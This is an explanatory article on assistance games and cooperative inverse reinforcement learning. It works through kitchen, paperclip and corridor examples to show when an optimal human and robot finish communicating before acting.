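# Communication before action in assistance games: when optimal agents talk and when they act

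## What is an assistance game, and what counts as communication in one?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another without initially knowing what the other wants. The two players, a human and a machine, earn the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The machine can learn about the goal by asking or watching, or it can act on its current guess. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study how a system should behave when nobody has written down a complete objective for it. Whether the players do best by first settling what the human wants and then doing it depends on the details of the game.

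The standard definition comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The game, often called CIRL, is named after inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he regards CIRL as the simplest kind of assistance game, with one human who knows her goal from the outset. Other versions relax those assumptions.

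### A kitchen with two recipes

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot and a human preparing a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot does not know which. On every turn, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. If they make the right meal, both get a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Malik and colleagues give the human no way to name the dish, to imitate the trouble people have putting their wishes into words.

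In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the game consists of the following:

- *S*, the states of the world, which both players see. In the kitchen, a state is the set of ingredients prepared so far.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot. In the kitchen each has the same four: bread, meat, tomatoes, nothing.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability of the next state given the present one and both actions.
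- Θ, the set of possible goals, and *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), a single reward function for both players whose value depends on the actual goal θ. In the kitchen θ is the recipe.
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and goals that both players know.
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward *t* turns away counts for γᵗ times its face value.

The game starts with *s*₀ and θ drawn from the prior. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed during play. On each turn both players see the state, choose their actions, collect the reward and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πᴴ and the robot's policy πᴿ can both use everything that has happened so far, but only πᴴ can also use θ. An optimal policy pair maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

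The robot's knowledge of θ at any moment is its belief *b*, a probability for each recipe. When the human takes action *a*, the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) · πᴴ(*a* | *s*, θ),

where ∝ means that the results then need scaling to add up to 1. Say the robot starts at 0.4 for the sandwich and 0.6 for the soup. It expects the human to begin with bread 80% of the time if she wants a sandwich and 30% of the time if she wants soup. She begins with bread. The products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which add up to 0.50, so the robot now gives the sandwich 0.64 and the soup 0.36. Bread has no fixed meaning, though. If the robot had expected bread half the time under either recipe, its belief would have stayed at 0.4 and 0.6. How much an action tells depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted the other dish.

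### Why teach, and why learn

The definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the players a reason to do both. The kitchen example shows how. Suppose that the meal has to be ready in two turns and that the recipes are equally likely. The robot can safely prepare meat on the first turn, since both recipes need exactly one unit of it. The human could also safely prepare bread whichever dish she wants, but then the robot would start the second turn without knowing the recipe. A sandwich would need one more unit of bread and no tomatoes, while soup would need two units of tomatoes, one from each player. The robot would have to guess, and the meal would come out right half the time. If she instead prepares bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, the robot learns the recipe in time and they always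 succeed. Neither way of choosing her first move brings any immediate reward, and the second is better only because it lets the robot choose the right ingredient on the next turn.

Information is useful to the robot only to the extent that it changes what the robot will do. Hadfield-Menell discussed a system for designing computer chips with Filan, and expected its learning to stay narrow. The system could in principle learn about all of a person's preferences, but only those relevant to chip design would help it do its job.

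Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were watching. Applied naively, it has the robot adopt the person's reward as its own, so a robot that sees someone go for their morning coffee tries to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot makes coffee for the person, who therefore has a reason to show it where the spare beans are.

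### One planner in place of two

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. This makes an optimal pair of rules easier to find than in general problems where two players know different things and each one's best move depends on the other's rule. The known algorithms for those general problems take doubly exponential time.

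Suppose a coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Because it doesn't know what the human wants, it gives her a decision rule with one action for each possible goal, such as bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. It gives the robot a single action. The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator sees what she did and updates its belief. This works because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. The hidden state is therefore the pair (*s*, θ), with |*S*| · |Θ| possibilities, and for every policy pair in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward.

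It follows that some optimal policy pair depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief. (The human of course uses θ as well.) Statisticians call such a summary of the past a sufficient statistic. If two histories leave the same food on the counter and the same probabilities in the robot's belief, the same next move is right after both, and it does not matter whether the robot got there through conversation or by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) spells out the human's half: both players know the prior, so the human can compute the robot's belief too, and her best policy takes it into account. Nothing in this calls for a separate marker meaning "still talking". If optimal play has a moment at which talk stops and work begins, then there is an optimal pair in which state and belief alone settle when that moment comes. (Where there is a deadline,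 the number of turns left counts as part of the state.)

The reduction also requires a lot of computation, because the coordinator chooses among |*A*ᴴ| to the power |Θ| decision rules, times |*A*ᴿ| robot actions. In the two-recipe kitchen that makes 4² × 4 = 64 options a turn; with eight recipes it would be 4⁸ × 4 = 262,144. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth. Because the human knows the full state, their method can calculate her best reply to any given robot plan directly, without searching through all her possible rules, so only the robot's four actions remain. The method also covers humans who make mistakes, provided that the chance of each action depends on how good the action really is.

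The optimum also assumes that the players settled on their rules before the human learned θ. That is a strong assumption even in the two-turn kitchen, where several optimal pairs of rules clash. Suppose the robot starts with bread this time. In one optimal pair, the human makes meat if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. In another, she makes bread for a sandwich and meat for soup. Each pair succeeds every time, but meat means "sandwich" in the first and "soup" in the second. If the human follows the first rule and the robot follows the second, she will make meat for a sandwich and the robot will add tomatoes for soup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to later work, and concede that nobody can program the human half of the pair.

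### An earlier model with a fixed human

Two years before CIRL, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduced much of the same formal structure. Its hidden-goal Markov decision process has states, a finite set of goals, actions for a person and for an assistant, transitions, rewards and starting distributions. Unlike CIRL, it also specifies the person's policy π as part of the problem. The person chooses actions based on the current state and the goal, not necessarily well, and without considering what the assistant believes. Because the person is therefore part of the environment, the assistant faces a POMDP directly, without any coordinator.

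Fern and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes and twelve graduate students as cooks. They compared two approximate methods of choosing the assistant's actions. One cut the students' actions by 64%. The other cut them by 54% and tended to wait until the assistant's belief strongly favored one dish, while the first stepped in sooner. The period of watching before acting was therefore a by-product of an approximation.

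This model cannot represent teaching, because a person with a fixed policy will not switch from bread to tomatoes just because the robot needs information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the key difference from their own model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) still cites both works for the idea of an assistance game, and later work has found it hard to avoid assuming a fixed human policy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets up its problem as an assistance game and then fixes a model of how the user talks, which leaves a POMDP for the assistant alone. "Optimal" there has the weaker sense of the best response to that model of the user, so an optimal assistant can still serve a real person badly if she behaves differently.

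### Saying and doing

In CIRL, a spoken word, if the game allows one, is an element of *A*ᴴ like any other human action. Communicative actions can still be distinguished from physical ones, which change the world. A communicative action leaves the world as it would have been had the player done nothing. It directly affects the reward only through the effort or lost turn needed to send it, and all its other effects go through the other player's belief. If sending it has no direct effect on the reward, it is cheap talk.

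Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition divides each player's actions into external actions, which change the world but not the conversation, and messages, which include requests, questions, answers and corrections. One kind of message also carries out the task, as when an assistant replies to a user's query, so the line between talking and acting is not quite the line between words and deeds.

Physical actions also convey information. When the human adds tomatoes to the soup in the two-turn kitchen, the robot learns which dish she wants as surely as if she had said so. An assistant's own action can also elicit information from the human. In the version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' game that lets users respond, the user corrects a wrong reply, and the assistant updates its belief from the correction by the same rule it would apply to the answer to a question.

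Physical actions sometimes serve as messages. Hadfield-Menell described to Filan a person who moves through a practice maze while a robot watches, before the robot has to act in a similar maze. If the person does not care how the practice goes and every step carries the same penalty, the steps can serve as a code, with left and right standing for the digits of a number that gives the value of each square. This tells the robot far more than walking to a good square would, but only if the robot reads the code correctly. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same weakness in a game where the human is still learning which of several options is best. Treating her choices purely as signals can give optimal learning, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them by a different scheme.

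### Two meanings of "communicate, then act"

The rules of a game can separate communication from action. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) lets the human either state the entire reward function in a single turn or do nothing, and assumes that the agent will know the true reward after a certain time. The apprenticeship game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is likewise defined as a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. Designers can also build the separation into the players' algorithms without changing the game, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), where the human opens each communication phase with a prearranged sequence of actions.

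Or the game may allow both talk and work on every turn, so that any separation between them comes from the players' policies rather than the rules. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' game, the assistant may ask or act on each of its turns, and it asks when the estimated value of asking, after accounting for the downsides, is higher than the value of acting immediately. Filan suggested an extreme case in which the human has a keyboard. In at least one equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing its policy alone), she types out her reward function first, although the rules don't require it, and the robot does everything else.

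A modified kitchen produces a split of this second kind. Suppose the human can only press a button for one of two dishes, which she does on the first turn. The dishes are equally likely and share no ingredients, and one wrong ingredient spoils the meal. The robot can start cooking while she presses, or wait a turn. If it starts at once, it has to guess, and the meal succeeds half the time. If it waits, the meal always succeeds but comes one turn later, so the reward shrinks by the factor γ. Waiting is therefore better whenever γ is above ½. In that case, the robot behaves exactly as it would if the rules barred it from the ingredients on the first turn. An observer could tell the two situations apart only if a parameter changed. At γ = 0.4, for example, the optimal robot guesses and starts cooking at once, while the barred robot still waits. In the two-turn kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes,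 optimal play has no split, because both players put food on the counter from the first turn and the robot learns the recipe from what the human puts there.

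## What follows when the rules fix a learning phase and then an action phase?

The apprenticeship game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define has two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting, and the robot learns about θ from what the human does. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. The switch happens at a fixed time, whether or not the robot has worked out the goal, so neither player decides when to stop communicating. The game models apprenticeship learning, a common way of teaching robots in which a person demonstrates a task and the robot then carries out a similar one.

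The players can still choose how to use each phase. The human's best demonstration depends on what the robot will do with it, so it is easier to analyze the action phase first and then the learning phase.

### Why the robot acts on its average guess

The robot learns nothing more about θ during deployment, so its belief stays as the learning phase left it. It has to pick one plan and follow it whatever θ happens to be. To score a plan, it takes the reward that the plan would earn under each possible θ and weights it by the probability of that θ. In both of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, reward is linear in θ, which means that the average reward of an action is the same as its reward at the average goal:

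E[*R*(*s*, *a*; θ)] = *R*(*s*, *a*; E[θ]).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result as a theorem: in the deployment phase, the optimal robot maximises reward as though the mean of its belief were the true θ. (If reward is not linear in θ, the robot has to average the reward function itself, and plugging in the mean θ can give a different answer.)

The rule uses only the mean of the robot's belief about θ and ignores how unsure the robot is. A robot certain that θ is ½ behaves the same as one that thinks 0.05 and 0.95 are equally likely. The mean is enough in the apprenticeship game because the robot has finished learning by the time it acts. It would be a poor rule if more information were coming, as in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, where the agent acts before it knows the reward function. That agent's early actions should leave it able to pursue whichever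 goal it later learns about, and a plan for the average goal might not do that.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the robot starts out thinking every value equally likely. Each phase lasts for a single action. In the learning phase the human makes two items, and in the deployment phase the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Both players' output counts towards the shared reward:

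| | Only paperclips | Some of each | Only staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (2, or 1 of each) | 2θ | 1 | 2(1 − θ) |
| Robot (90, or 50 of each) | 90θ | 50 | 90(1 − θ) |

The robot compares its three options at the mean of its belief, by the theorem. It makes 90 paperclips if the mean is above 5/9, 90 staples if the mean is below 4/9, and 50 of each if the mean is between the two.

In what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert, the human ignores the robot and does whatever earns the most on her own turn. She makes two paperclips if θ is above ½, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. If a robot that knows this sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼, and makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, the mean is ¾ and it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50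 of each. In effect, the robot copies her on a larger scale. It is also doing inverse reinforcement learning, which is its best response to an expert demonstrator.

The human's best response to this robot is different. Since she knows how it will react, she can add its output to her own:

- Two paperclips lead to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51.
- Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).

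One of each beats two paperclips when 92θ < 51, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). It beats two staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). So she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The expert almost always makes two of a kind in that range.

When θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She deliberately gives a slightly worse demonstration because the expert's would have made a mild preference for staples look like a strong one.

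Once the robot knows that she is doing this, it can infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and from one of each that θ lies in a narrow band around ½. Its best replies are the same three as before, so neither player gains by changing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give these thresholds as the game's optimal equilibrium and use them to prove that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that expects it. A robot that still expected expert demonstration would take one of each to mean that θ is exactly ½, when it might be 0.49. In this game the mistake doesn't reduce the reward, because 50 of each is the best reply either way.

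### How much the better demonstration is worth

The expert pair earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger value averages ¾, so the pair averages 69. The better demonstration earns more only when θ is between the two thresholds, an interval of width 10/92, or about 11% of possible goals. Its advantage is 5 at θ = ½ (51 against 46) and falls linearly to zero at each threshold. The average gain is therefore the area of a triangle, ½ × 10/92 × 5 = 25/92, or about 0.27.

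The gain is only 0.4% on a base of 69 because the expert pair left little room for improvement. If the robot knew θ exactly and the human made her favourite item, they would average 5/18, or about 0.28, more than the expert pair. The better demonstration achieves nearly 98% of that improvement with one of only three possible signals. With no information about θ, the robot would make 50 of each item and the average total would be 51.5, so the expert's demonstration had already provided most of the benefit of a learning phase. The example proves that experts can be suboptimal teachers, but it gives no reason to think that they are generally bad ones.

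The example also shows that the best demonstration need not be the most informative one. To illustrate the robot's inference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who divides the range of θ into thirds, making two staples for the lowest third, one of each for the middle and two paperclips for the top. Her three actions are equally likely, so her choice conveys about 1.58 bits, the most that a choice among three can. The expert conveys 1 bit and the optimal human about 1.39. Yet she averages 68.1 with a robot that understands her, which is less than the expert. At θ = 0.35, she makes one of each and they earn 51, when two staples would have led to 59.8. Her choice gives the robot more precise information about the middle of the range, but it groups together goals that call for different actions from the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between their model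 and research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is itself the aim.

How far the human departs from expert behaviour also depends on how much her own output matters. If her two items were worth nothing, she would make one of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, the same range in which a robot that knew θ would make 50 of each. Her actual range is only about 0.001 narrower at each end, because two items are so few compared with the robot's 90. If she could make 20 items of one kind or ten of each, the range would narrow to between 5/11 and 6/11. When the learning phase produces useful work, the human therefore has a reason to act like an expert, but that reason weakens as the deployment phase grows in importance.

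Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach the system quickly, even when the system assumes they are maximising reward. They warn that wrong assumptions about users are a well-known source of software faults. The paperclip robot's wrong assumption doesn't hurt its performance, but it might if the robot had more possible responses.

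A human who doesn't yet know what she wants can face a similar choice between performing and informing. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who chooses repeatedly among options and learns what they are worth to her only from the rewards she receives. A robot helps her earn as much as possible. They find that a strategy that earns more when she acts alone can earn less with the robot's help than one that better shows the robot what she has learned. Their problem has no separate learning phase, so the conflict between doing well and being informative doesn't depend on the apprenticeship game's fixed phases.

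The two players also need a way to arrive at the better pair of policies. In the paperclip game, one round of adjustment is enough. The robot adjusts its policy to the expert's, the human adjusts hers to the robot's, and the robot then has no reason to change again. This is not guaranteed in larger games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* considers players who meet repeatedly and learn as they go. In its algorithms, the human changes her policy rarely, so that her actions keep a stable meaning, while the assistant adapts quickly. The algorithms are guaranteed only to approach a certain fraction of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned.

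### Teaching a robot to navigate a grid

For a larger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated robot on a grid. For the first half of the time, the human steers the robot, starting from the middle of the grid. The robot then starts again from a random position and steers itself. The reward at each cell is a weighted sum of features, which are smooth bumps centred on places that both players know. Only the human knows the weights, each between −1 and 1, so the robot doesn't know which of these places are good or how good they are.

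The robot learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that treats the human as roughly but not perfectly optimal. It adds up how much of each feature the demonstrated path took in, and looks for weights that would make a person collect those amounts on average. To find her exact best response, the human would have to plan over the state of the world, the true weights and the robot's belief all at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced this with a simpler rule, under which she picks the path τ that maximises

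φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, and the first term is the reward she collects while demonstrating. φ_θ is the list of totals the robot would expect on average from someone whose true weights are θ. The second term penalises the squared distance between the two lists, and η sets how much reward she will sacrifice to avoid the penalty. Ideally the penalty would be the reward the robot later loses through its mistaken inference, but calculating that takes a lot of computation, so the formula uses the squared distance instead.

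In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the map has two good areas. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is and little else. The demonstrator using the rule visits both areas, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an instructive demonstration, and the robot infers a map much closer to the true one. The expert's path collects more reward during the learning phase, but it is of limited use to a robot that will start somewhere else.

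They then drew 500 sets of weights at random and had both kinds of demonstrator teach the robot each set, once with maps of 3 features and once with maps of 10. The main measure was regret, the difference between what the robot would have earned by planning with the true weights and what it earned with the weights it inferred. Instructive demonstration led to significantly lower regret (p < 0.0001). It also did better on two other measures, which compared the inferred rewards with the true ones and the paths predicted from each. Its advantage on those two measures was larger with 3 features, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

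A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfection also has trouble, because many different sets of weights have the same best path and the human can't show which set she means. Regret was lowest between these extremes. When the robot allows for some error, the human has more ways to communicate, even if she never makes a mistake.

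This is good evidence that teaching helps when the teacher understands the learner. But the "human" was a program that knew the true weights, had a model of the robot's inference and used a value of η tuned beforehand, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people would teach. Learning also took up half the time in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether a quarter would have been enough.

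### What the fixed order gives up

Suppose the paperclip robot reaches deployment believing that θ is either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal odds. It makes 50 of each item, for a reward of 50. Making 90 of the right item would be worth 85.5 in either case, but the robot does not know which item is right. One more question would raise the expected reward by 35.5, but the rules of the apprenticeship game don't allow the robot to ask it. Because the length of the learning phase doesn't depend on the robot's belief, the phase can also be too long. If it lasts ten turns and the robot has learned everything it needs after two, it still has to wait eight more before it can start on its own.

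*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and nine colleagues, examines what is lost when a system learns and acts in separate phases. Three of them had also worked on CIRL. In an interview on the TalkRL podcast, Shah compared two designs for a helpful system. In the first, reward learning, one module interacts with the human and forms a guess, possibly a probability distribution, about her reward function. A second module then uses that guess to choose actions that maximise expected reward. In the second design, assistance, a single planner handles both the learning and the acting.

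Shah claims that reward learning is equivalent to assistance restricted to problems that are "communicative" and have two phases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a communicative problem as one in which the human's choice of action has no effect on how the world changes. Shah agreed with podcast host Robin Chauhan's description of a two-phase system as one that finishes communicating in the first phase and can't ask anything in the second.

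Two-phase communicative problems should match reward learning. Apart from any penalty for taking them, the human's actions in a communicative problem matter only for the robot's belief, so a robot that starts work after the last answer needs only the belief it has at that point. One can therefore split the problem there, without loss, into a module that produces the belief and a module that acts on it. Conversely, one can write a reward-learning system as a game in which its questions and the human's answers are the actions of the first phase and its later behaviour is the second phase.

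Both directions require the questions to help with the later task. A module designed only to estimate θ as precisely as possible could make the same mistake as the human who divided the range into thirds. The apprenticeship game meets only one of Shah's restrictions. It has two phases, but it isn't communicative, because the human's paperclips and staples are real goods. Her best demonstration therefore has to balance teaching against production, which someone who only answers questions doesn't have to do.

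On the TalkRL podcast, Shah named three advantages of assistance that a system loses when it separates learning from acting. One is the ability to plan around an answer it expects to get later, as when a robot makes a pie crust before it can ask about the filling. To do this, the robot must treat asking a question as an action in its plan. A reward-learning system cannot, because separate modules ask the questions and plan the actions.

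Another advantage of combining learning with action is that the robot can better judge which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a new household robot whose learning module tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks what time she likes dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and then where she would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All of these bear on her reward function. To recognise that the last question can wait, the robot must predict what situations it will face, and such predictions belong to the planning module. This objection is strongest against a learning module that has no information about the later task. With a good forecast, the module could skip the question about aliens even in a strict two-phase design. But it could not postpone the question until a landing looked likely, so the designer would have to choose between having the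 robot ask about remote possibilities in advance and leaving it to guess if one of them occurred.

The third is that an assistant can learn from a person who is getting on with her work. In Shah's example, a robot sees someone collecting ingredients for baking and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward-learning system could watch her make an entire cake and help with the next one, but not with the first. To help with the first cake, the robot has to keep learning after it starts to act and learn from human actions that change the world, and Shah's two restrictions rule out both.

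A system with a training period is not necessarily playing an apprenticeship game. Shah distinguishes between how engineers train a system and what the system does afterwards. Engineers can use human feedback to train a system that keeps asking questions and learning about its user's goals once in use, or one that settles on an estimate of the reward and then optimises it without learning more about what the human wants. The deployment phase of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game describes only the second kind.

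An early proposal in this research had a learning phase followed by an action phase. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes what it calls a very naive sketch of an alignment strategy, which was to collect a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer human values from it by inverse reinforcement learning, and train an AI to maximise those values. Researchers saw many problems with the idea, and the retrospective presents CIRL as an attempt to address some of them. In terms of the apprenticeship game, the proposal has a learning phase without a teacher. Most people whose behaviour was recorded on the internet were not trying to teach a machine, so they had no reason to choose instructive actions, as the human does in the game by making one paperclip and one staple.

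## When is it optimal to finish communicating before acting?

In the apprenticeship game the rules put all the teaching first. If the rules instead let both players talk and work on every turn, they can still choose to send every message before anyone starts the task, or they can spread the messages through it. Sending everything first is optimal if the following conditions all hold:

- Messages are free. They cost no reward and use up no turn.
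- The human knows θ at the start, and θ does not change.
- θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other might need to hear.
- The opening message can carry everything about θ that bears on the robot's choices, and it arrives at once and without errors.
- The players share a code, so the robot knows what the message means.

### Moving the messages to the front

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves a more general result about teams whose members each see part of the world. On every turn, the members observe, then send messages, then act. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no team can do better than one whose members report everything they have just observed on every turn and then choose the best actions given those reports. The proof takes a team that communicates in some other way, such as by keeping quiet or lying,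 and constructs a team that reports everything but acts identically. This is possible because each member can work out what the others would have said in the original team.

Pynadath and Tambe do not discuss assistance games, but one can derive the case for talking first by adapting their proof. Take any policy pair in which the human's messages are scattered through the task, and call it the old pair. Assume that neither player randomises. This loses nothing, since some optimal pair in a game with a shared reward never randomises, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Now build a new pair:

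1. Before the first physical action, the human sends θ. Neither player sends anything after that.
2. On each turn, the robot works out what the human would have said by then under the old pair. It can do this because it knows θ, her old policy and everything that has happened so far.
3. The robot takes the physical action that its old policy prescribes after those messages.
4. The human takes the same physical actions as before. If the old robot would have asked her something, she can work out the question, because the robot has seen nothing that she has not.

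Both pairs take the same first physical actions, so the next state has the same probabilities under each. The same is true on every later turn, so the two pairs earn the same expected reward. The new robot also knows θ from the start, so it can choose a better action than the old robot's wherever it sees one. Therefore, for every policy pair, there is one that sends θ first and earns at least as much.

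*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* contains a shorter argument that covers only optimal play. No pair can earn more than a pair whose robot knows the goal from the start. A free opening message can tell the robot the goal, so the players can earn just as much. The longer argument shows that any players, even those far from optimal, lose nothing by sending all their messages before they act.

Free messages also make the best policies much easier to find. Pynadath and Tambe prove that planning for a team is NEXP-complete in general, so the worst cases take at least exponential time. Polynomial time is enough if messages are free and the members' observations together reveal the whole state. In the standard assistance game, the observations do reveal the whole state because the human sees everything. Once she has sent θ, the players have an ordinary planning problem and don't need to track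 beliefs.

### When talking first is strictly better

So far, the argument shows only that talking first is never worse; it may be no better. In the two-turn kitchen, where meat is a safe start for the robot, the players already succeed every time, so an opening message would not help.

To see when an opening message does help, let *Q*(*a*; θ) be the expected total reward if the robot's first physical action is *a*, the human does her best alongside it, and both know θ from the second turn on. If the human sends θ before the first action, the robot can choose a different action for each goal, and the pair earns

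E[max over *a* of *Q*(*a*; θ)].

If she sends it after the first action, the robot has to choose one action for all goals, and the pair earns

max over *a* of E[*Q*(*a*; θ)].

The first quantity is at least as large as the second, and the difference is the value of information for the first action. This value is zero if one action is best for every goal the robot considers possible; otherwise, talking first is strictly better. For example, in the kitchen where the two dishes share no ingredients, a free message before the first turn would save the robot from having to either guess or wait.

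Doing nothing also counts as a first action. If delay is harmless, waiting a turn suits every goal, and the human can speak on the second turn just as well as on the first.

If sending the message reduces the reward by *c*, it is worth sending before the first action only if its benefit exceeds *c*. Even then, postponing it may be better if the players might later find that they don't need it.

### How much the message has to contain

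The robot needs enough information to pick the best plan, which can be much less than it would need to identify θ. Suppose a robot has to leave a parcel at the front desk of the recipient's building, and the recipient is one of eight people, four in each of two buildings. Naming the person takes three bits, since 2³ = 8, but naming the building takes only one. Once the robot knows the building, learning the name wouldn't change what it does, so the other two bits are worth nothing.

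The same reasoning works for any set of goals. The human can group goals that share the same best plan and tell the robot which group her goal is in. The robot's plan is then best for every goal she might have meant, so the pair earns as much as if the robot knew θ. With *k* groups, this takes log₂ *k* bits, rounded up. If the robot had to carry the parcel to the person's own door, there would be eight different plans and it would need all three bits. The human who divided θ into thirds in the paperclip game instead grouped goals that called for different plans.

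Whether a shorter message is better depends on the penalty for sending each message. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents who incur a penalty for exchanging messages and whose combined observations reveal the whole state. If every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than one in which the agents report what they observe. This no longer holds if the penalties differ. Agents that know their own *x* and *y* coordinates might then do better to send only one of them, or only their distance from an agreed landmark. In the parcel example, a human who can send messages without penalty might as well give the name. If each bit took a step to send, giving the name would delay the parcel by two steps for no benefit.

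In some models, the rules require the players to finish communicating before anyone acts. In the communication game of *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), two players each make a private observation and exchange bits, and then a third player takes a single action that determines everyone's reward. In a longer task, a designer could impose the same order without lowering the players' reward if the five conditions held, because the players could do no better by talking later. If the conditions don't hold, imposing this order may lower their reward.

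### Four rooms off two corridors

In the next example, messages take time. A robot stands where two corridors meet, with two rooms at the far end of each. The human wants it to go to one of the four rooms, and the robot considers them equally likely. She can send one bit per step, so it takes her two steps to specify the room, one for the corridor and one for the room within it. The corridors are too narrow for the robot to turn around in, so if it takes the wrong one, it finds out at the far end and loses six steps in all.

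A robot that guesses the corridor is wrong half the time, so guessing delays it by an average of three steps, while waiting for the corridor bit delays it by one. The human should therefore send that bit first, and the robot should stand still until it arrives.

The robot doesn't need the room bit until it reaches the doors. If it can listen while it walks, the human should send the room bit during the walk, when it costs no time. If the robot has to stop to listen, the bit costs a step wherever she sends it. Suppose that a wrong door costs four extra steps. Guessing the door would then cost two steps on average, so the bit is worth a one-step stop. Compared with a robot that knew the room from the outset, the average number of steps lost is:

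| | Robot can listen while walking | Robot must stop to listen |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the corridor, get the room bit on the way | 3 | 4 |
| Get the corridor bit first, the room bit on the way | 1 | 2 |
| Get both bits before leaving | 2 | 2 |

If the robot can listen while walking, the best policy is to communicate for one step and then talk and work at the same time. Finishing the conversation before setting off wastes a step. The exchange argument fails here because moving the room bit to the front delays the walk. Each bit needs to arrive only before the first action that depends on it. The corridor bit affects the robot's first step, while the room bit affects only what it does at the end.

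If the robot has to stop to listen, the conversation takes two steps whether or not the players finish it before the walk. Finishing it before the walk is then optimal, but so is stopping at the doors to finish it.

Other changes to the example also affect the answer:

- If the robot already has a good idea of the corridor, it may not be worth waiting. With a probability *p* of guessing wrong, guessing costs 6*p* steps, so the robot should wait only if *p* is above 1/6.
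- If a message could carry two bits, the human could name the room in the first step. Talking first would lose one step, which is as good as any other policy.
- If the robot could turn around at any point and listen while walking, it could set off at random while the corridor bit was on its way. Half the time it would be going the right way and lose nothing. Otherwise it would have to undo one step, for a loss of two. The average loss is one step, the same as for waiting.

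In the last case, choosing the wrong corridor no longer causes a long delay, because the human can correct the mistake almost immediately. The mistake adds the full six steps only when the robot can't turn back after the bit arrives.

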